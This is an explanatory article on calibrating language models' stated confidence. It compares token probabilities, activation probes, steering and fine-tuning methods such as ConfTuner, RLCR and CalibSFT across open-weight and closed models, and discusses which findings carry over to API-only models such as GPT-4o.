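To save money on testing, a company might compare stated confidence, agreement and other signals on an open-weight model it runs itself, then use the best one with a closed model. Kumar and colleagues tested whether such a ranking also holds for closed models. They ranked eight methods that need only a model's replies, first on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and then on each closed model, using the same dataset each time.

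The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37. Among the four open-weight models, the rankings of the same eight methods had an average correlation of 0.62. Results from one closed model were hardly more useful for another, since the average correlation across all the closed models and datasets was 0.13. On the easiest clicking dataset, stated confidence was the best of the eight methods for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the worst for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, a measure of how many repeated clicks landed near the first one had an AUROC of 0.798. The company therefore has to pay for at least a small comparison on the closed model it intends to use.

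## What access to the weights adds

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has four options that GPT-4o's API doesn't offer. It can calculate the probability the model gives to any text in any context, train a small predictor on the model's internal activations, alter those activations while the model writes, and retrain the model to state better confidences. Each option has beaten plain stated confidence in at least some tests, mostly on small models.

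### Reading token probabilities in any context

APIs that return logprobs do so for the text the model has just written. With the weights, a user can place any answer after any prompt, run the model once over the whole text, and record the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. The geometric mean of these probabilities serves as the confidence score.

An answer's token probability depends heavily on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, put questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU to each of five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which gave 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model wrote a short guess and a probability in one reply, using the prompt from Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then kept every answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text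 before the answer when they measured its token probability.

| Score | Text before the answer | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Original prompt | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability | Question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability | Question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token probability | Original prompt, "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.757 | 0.308 |

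Stated confidence appears much better than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones when the token probabilities are read after the bare question, but worse on the same answers when they are read in the original prompt. The token AUROC was higher in the original prompt in all 20 combinations. In 8 of them, the choice of prompt reversed which signal was better, by more than chance could explain.

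ECE does not show how much the token probabilities changed between the two contexts. It was almost the same in both, but the mean token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the original prompt. The mean was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 in the original prompt. A correction fitted in one context would therefore fail in the other.

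Most of the change in AUROC came from telling the model to answer briefly. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, raised the token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so "Michio Sugeno" alone gets a low probability even if the model would have named Sugeno in its sentence. When the models chose a lettered option instead, the AUROC comparison shifted by only 0.043 on average, and the same signal always remained better. The problem persists in bigger models, since the shift was at least as large in four of them, with up to 72 billion parameters.

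These results make it hard to claim that one signal is better in general. For GPT-4o, Xia and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.701 for stated confidence and 0.678 for token probability. That difference of 0.023 is much smaller than the 0.189 difference between the bare question and the original prompt in Kim and Kang's averages. A user with API logprobs doesn't have to choose a context, because the API computes them in the prompt that produced the answer, where token probability did best.

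Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate, which an API user can do too. The models gave the standard correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. On TriviaQA, changing a correct answer from one accepted form to another changed the confidence by 11.4 points. A company that pastes answers into a fresh chat for rating should therefore keep the model's original wording.

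### Training a probe

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from them. To build one for confidence, a user would:

1. Run labelled questions through the model and save the activations **h** at the last token, from one layer.
2. Fit weights **w** and a constant b so that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + b))) predicts whether each answer is right.
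3. Calculate p for each new question.

The model itself doesn't change, and the extra calculation costs almost nothing.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* covers both closed and open-weight models. It tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by stated confidence alone, because their activations are inaccessible, and five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters by stated confidence and by probes. The table gives the AUROC of confidence measured after the model had answered:

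| Questions | GPT-5.4, stated | Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated | Open-weight average, stated | Open-weight average, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

In the open-weight models, the probes separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did on all three kinds of question. Their ECE was also lower, by 0.17 on facts, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. The ECE comparison favours the probes, though, because each was trained on about 1,000 labelled questions, while the stated confidences were uncorrected. Recalibrating the stated confidences on the same labels would probably remove much of the difference in ECE, but not the difference in AUROC.

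On mathematics, the stated confidences of the two closed models did better than the probes on open-weight models. Each model was rating its own answers, so the comparison isn't on equal terms. It also doesn't show whether a probe on GPT-5.4 would do better than that model's stated confidence, which only OpenAI can test.

A probe can also work before the model answers, which helps in deciding whether to pay for an answer. The study trained a second predictor to estimate the output of the post-answer probe from activations before the answer. On factual questions, this predictor's AUROC was 0.731, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary pre-answer probe and 0.756 for the post-answer probe. Waiting for the answer cost 2.3 to 2.5 times as much. However, a predictor trained on one kind of question, such as facts, did not work reliably on another, such as mathematics.

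### Where stated confidence comes from

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines why a model's stated confidence reflects so little of the information about accuracy in its activations. In three families of open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and its prediction rises as the activations move in that direction.

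In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. But the directions of the two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 is exactly perpendicular). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a usable estimate of its accuracy but fails to express it.

The finding is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the result shows only that the probes had little in common. The two signals could also still be correlated, because activations along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together.

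The relationship also depended on the prompt. With a different way of finding the directions, their cosine similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But the combined prompt asked for the confidence first, so the result doesn't show that reasoning before stating a confidence makes the stated confidence worse.

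In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reach a more favourable view of stated confidence. They asked whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it or earlier. In their main experiments, Gemma 3 27B read a question, its own answer, a line break and then a request for its confidence. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot reflect the request.

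Altering the activations at that line break nevertheless changed the stated confidence, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Altering the activations at the position just before the stated confidence had its largest effect in layers 30 to 35. Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Changes one token after the line break had no such effect. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as the answer is complete and to retrieve that assessment when asked.

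Gemma's stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Despite this additional information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

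A difference in timing helps reconcile the two papers. Miao and Ungar used activations from before the model had written an answer, while Kumaran and colleagues studied the confidence it stated afterwards. Confidence stated before answering can't draw on an assessment of the answer. Consistent with this, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports that stated confidence had a higher AUROC after answering than before for all five open-weight models and all three kinds of question.

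### Steering the stated confidence

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes. Miao and Ungar did this in three steps:

1. They asked for a confidence on the same questions under 11 instructions, which ranged from very doubtful to very sure, and saved the activations.
2. For each question, they subtracted the average activations behind confidences below 25% from those behind confidences above 75%. The average difference across questions is the steering vector.
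3. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model wrote its confidence.

For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, changing the multiple from −0.75 to +0.75 raised the mean stated confidence from 18% to 86%. Adding the same amount to every question would not calibrate the model, so Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question. They then chose the multiple that produced that confidence on average. The table gives the ECE on MATH, with *SteerConf*, the method that combines cautious and confident prompts, for comparison:

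| Model | As stated | *SteerConf* | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Steering cut the error to between a third and a tenth of its original size. But the target came from a probe trained on labelled questions, and each steered figure is the average of 50 stated confidences. A company that needs a number only for routing could use the probe's output directly and skip the 50 calls. Steering is more useful when the confidence has to appear in the model's own reply. Miao and Ungar don't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether the steered confidences were better at identifying wrong answers.

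### Training the model to state better confidences

Training changes the weights themselves, so each later question needs only an ordinary request. In *ConfTuner*, Li and colleagues have the model answer a question and then look at the probability qᵢ it gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100 as its confidence. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

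This loss is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its stated confidence from those probabilities. Suppose that after a wrong answer the model gives "95" a probability of 0.7 and "60" a probability of 0.3. The loss is 0.7 × 0.95² + 0.3 × 0.60² = 0.74, and moving probability from "95" to "60" lowers it. Over many questions, the loss is smallest when the model always states the number closest to its real chance of being right.

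The training used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and took four minutes on four graphics processors. These are averages over HotpotQA and four question sets that the models had not trained on:

| Model | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
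| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Li and colleagues also had the trained Llama rate GPT-4o's answers, which needs no access to GPT-4o's weights. The average ECE fell from 0.164 with GPT-4o's own confidences to 0.097 with Llama's. AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628, but about three-quarters of that gain came from StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. On the other four sets, it rose by less than 0.02.

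Another approach, RLCR, uses reinforcement learning. It gives each reply a reward of y − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence receives 0.99, a wrong one at 90% receives −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% receives −0.01. The model is therefore rewarded for being right, and penalized less for a wrong answer when it states low confidence.

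This approach is weak because the model learns only from the confidence values it states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before training, three open-weight models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies. They prove that training pushes the model towards a value in proportion to the probability that the model states it, so rarely stated values hardly become more common, and the clustering at high, round numbers can survive training meant to remove it.

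Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on example replies that cover the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and the reply's own score, which is 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right replies get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 is 60%, the true success rate. The model learns its reasoning only from the right replies, but it learns what confidence to state from both right and wrong ones.

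The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which trained only on mathematics. The other questions covered trivia, reading and general reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
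| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Rewarding only correctness barely changed calibration on mathematics and worsened it on the other questions. CalibSFT followed by RLCR did best on every measure without lowering accuracy, but it raised AUROC much less on the other questions (by 0.056) than on mathematics (by 0.144).

Training can also fail or have side effects. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state how many of ten sampled answers were right. The preregistered plan kept only training questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model almost always stated 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. This second experiment was not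 preregistered and needs repeating.

### What trained confidence tracks

A model trained to predict its own accuracy may learn to recognise its errors in general, or only something narrower. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. On topics held out from training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and this probability was 0.04 before training, and the trained predictions raised it to 0.73.

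The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on questions further from it. Consistency here means how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a single option, right or wrong. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic, its predictions on similar arithmetic had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency on questions about science or medicine.

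The difference matters most when a model keeps choosing the same wrong option. On unfamiliar topics, the trained models assigned high confidence to many such answers. Repeated sampling also misses these errors. In the company's test, GPT-4o gave four wrong answers at 95% confidence and repeated each in all five replies. This kind of training might lower the model's confidence in those four answers if the training set contained similar questions, but probably not otherwise.

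### What carries over to closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can use all of these methods on their own models, but their customers can't. OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that came closest to letting them. Customers also can't tell from a published method whether a vendor has used it, so they still have to measure the calibration of the confidences they receive.

Findings about prompts are the easiest to carry over to closed models because anyone can test them through an API. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compared asking for the confidence before and after the answer. Asking afterward raised AUROC in five of the six combinations of closed model and question type. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.79 on mathematics but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic, the one exception. ECE also improved in five of the six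 combinations. The company therefore has direct evidence from closed models that supports asking for the confidence after the answer.

The findings about activations are only indirect evidence about GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4o stores an assessment of its answer at the next token, or whether its accuracy and confidence directions are perpendicular. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o with its own data and methods. Even observable behaviour may not carry over between small open-weight models. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence dropped during conversations. The effect held on all six tests of that model, but it did not hold in any other model family or fully replicate in smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5.

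In the five open-weight models, a probe's AUROC was roughly 0.05 to 0.13 higher than that of stated confidence. On GPT-4.1, using only the API to measure agreement over ten samples raised AUROC by 0.12 over a single reply. These figures come from different questions, but they suggest that much of a probe's benefit is that it avoids repeated calls. That could matter to a company replacing GPT-4o if it has many enquiries and about 1,000 labelled examples. With fewer enquiries, it would probably be simpler to keep a closed model and repeat only the questions whose answers are about to go to customers.
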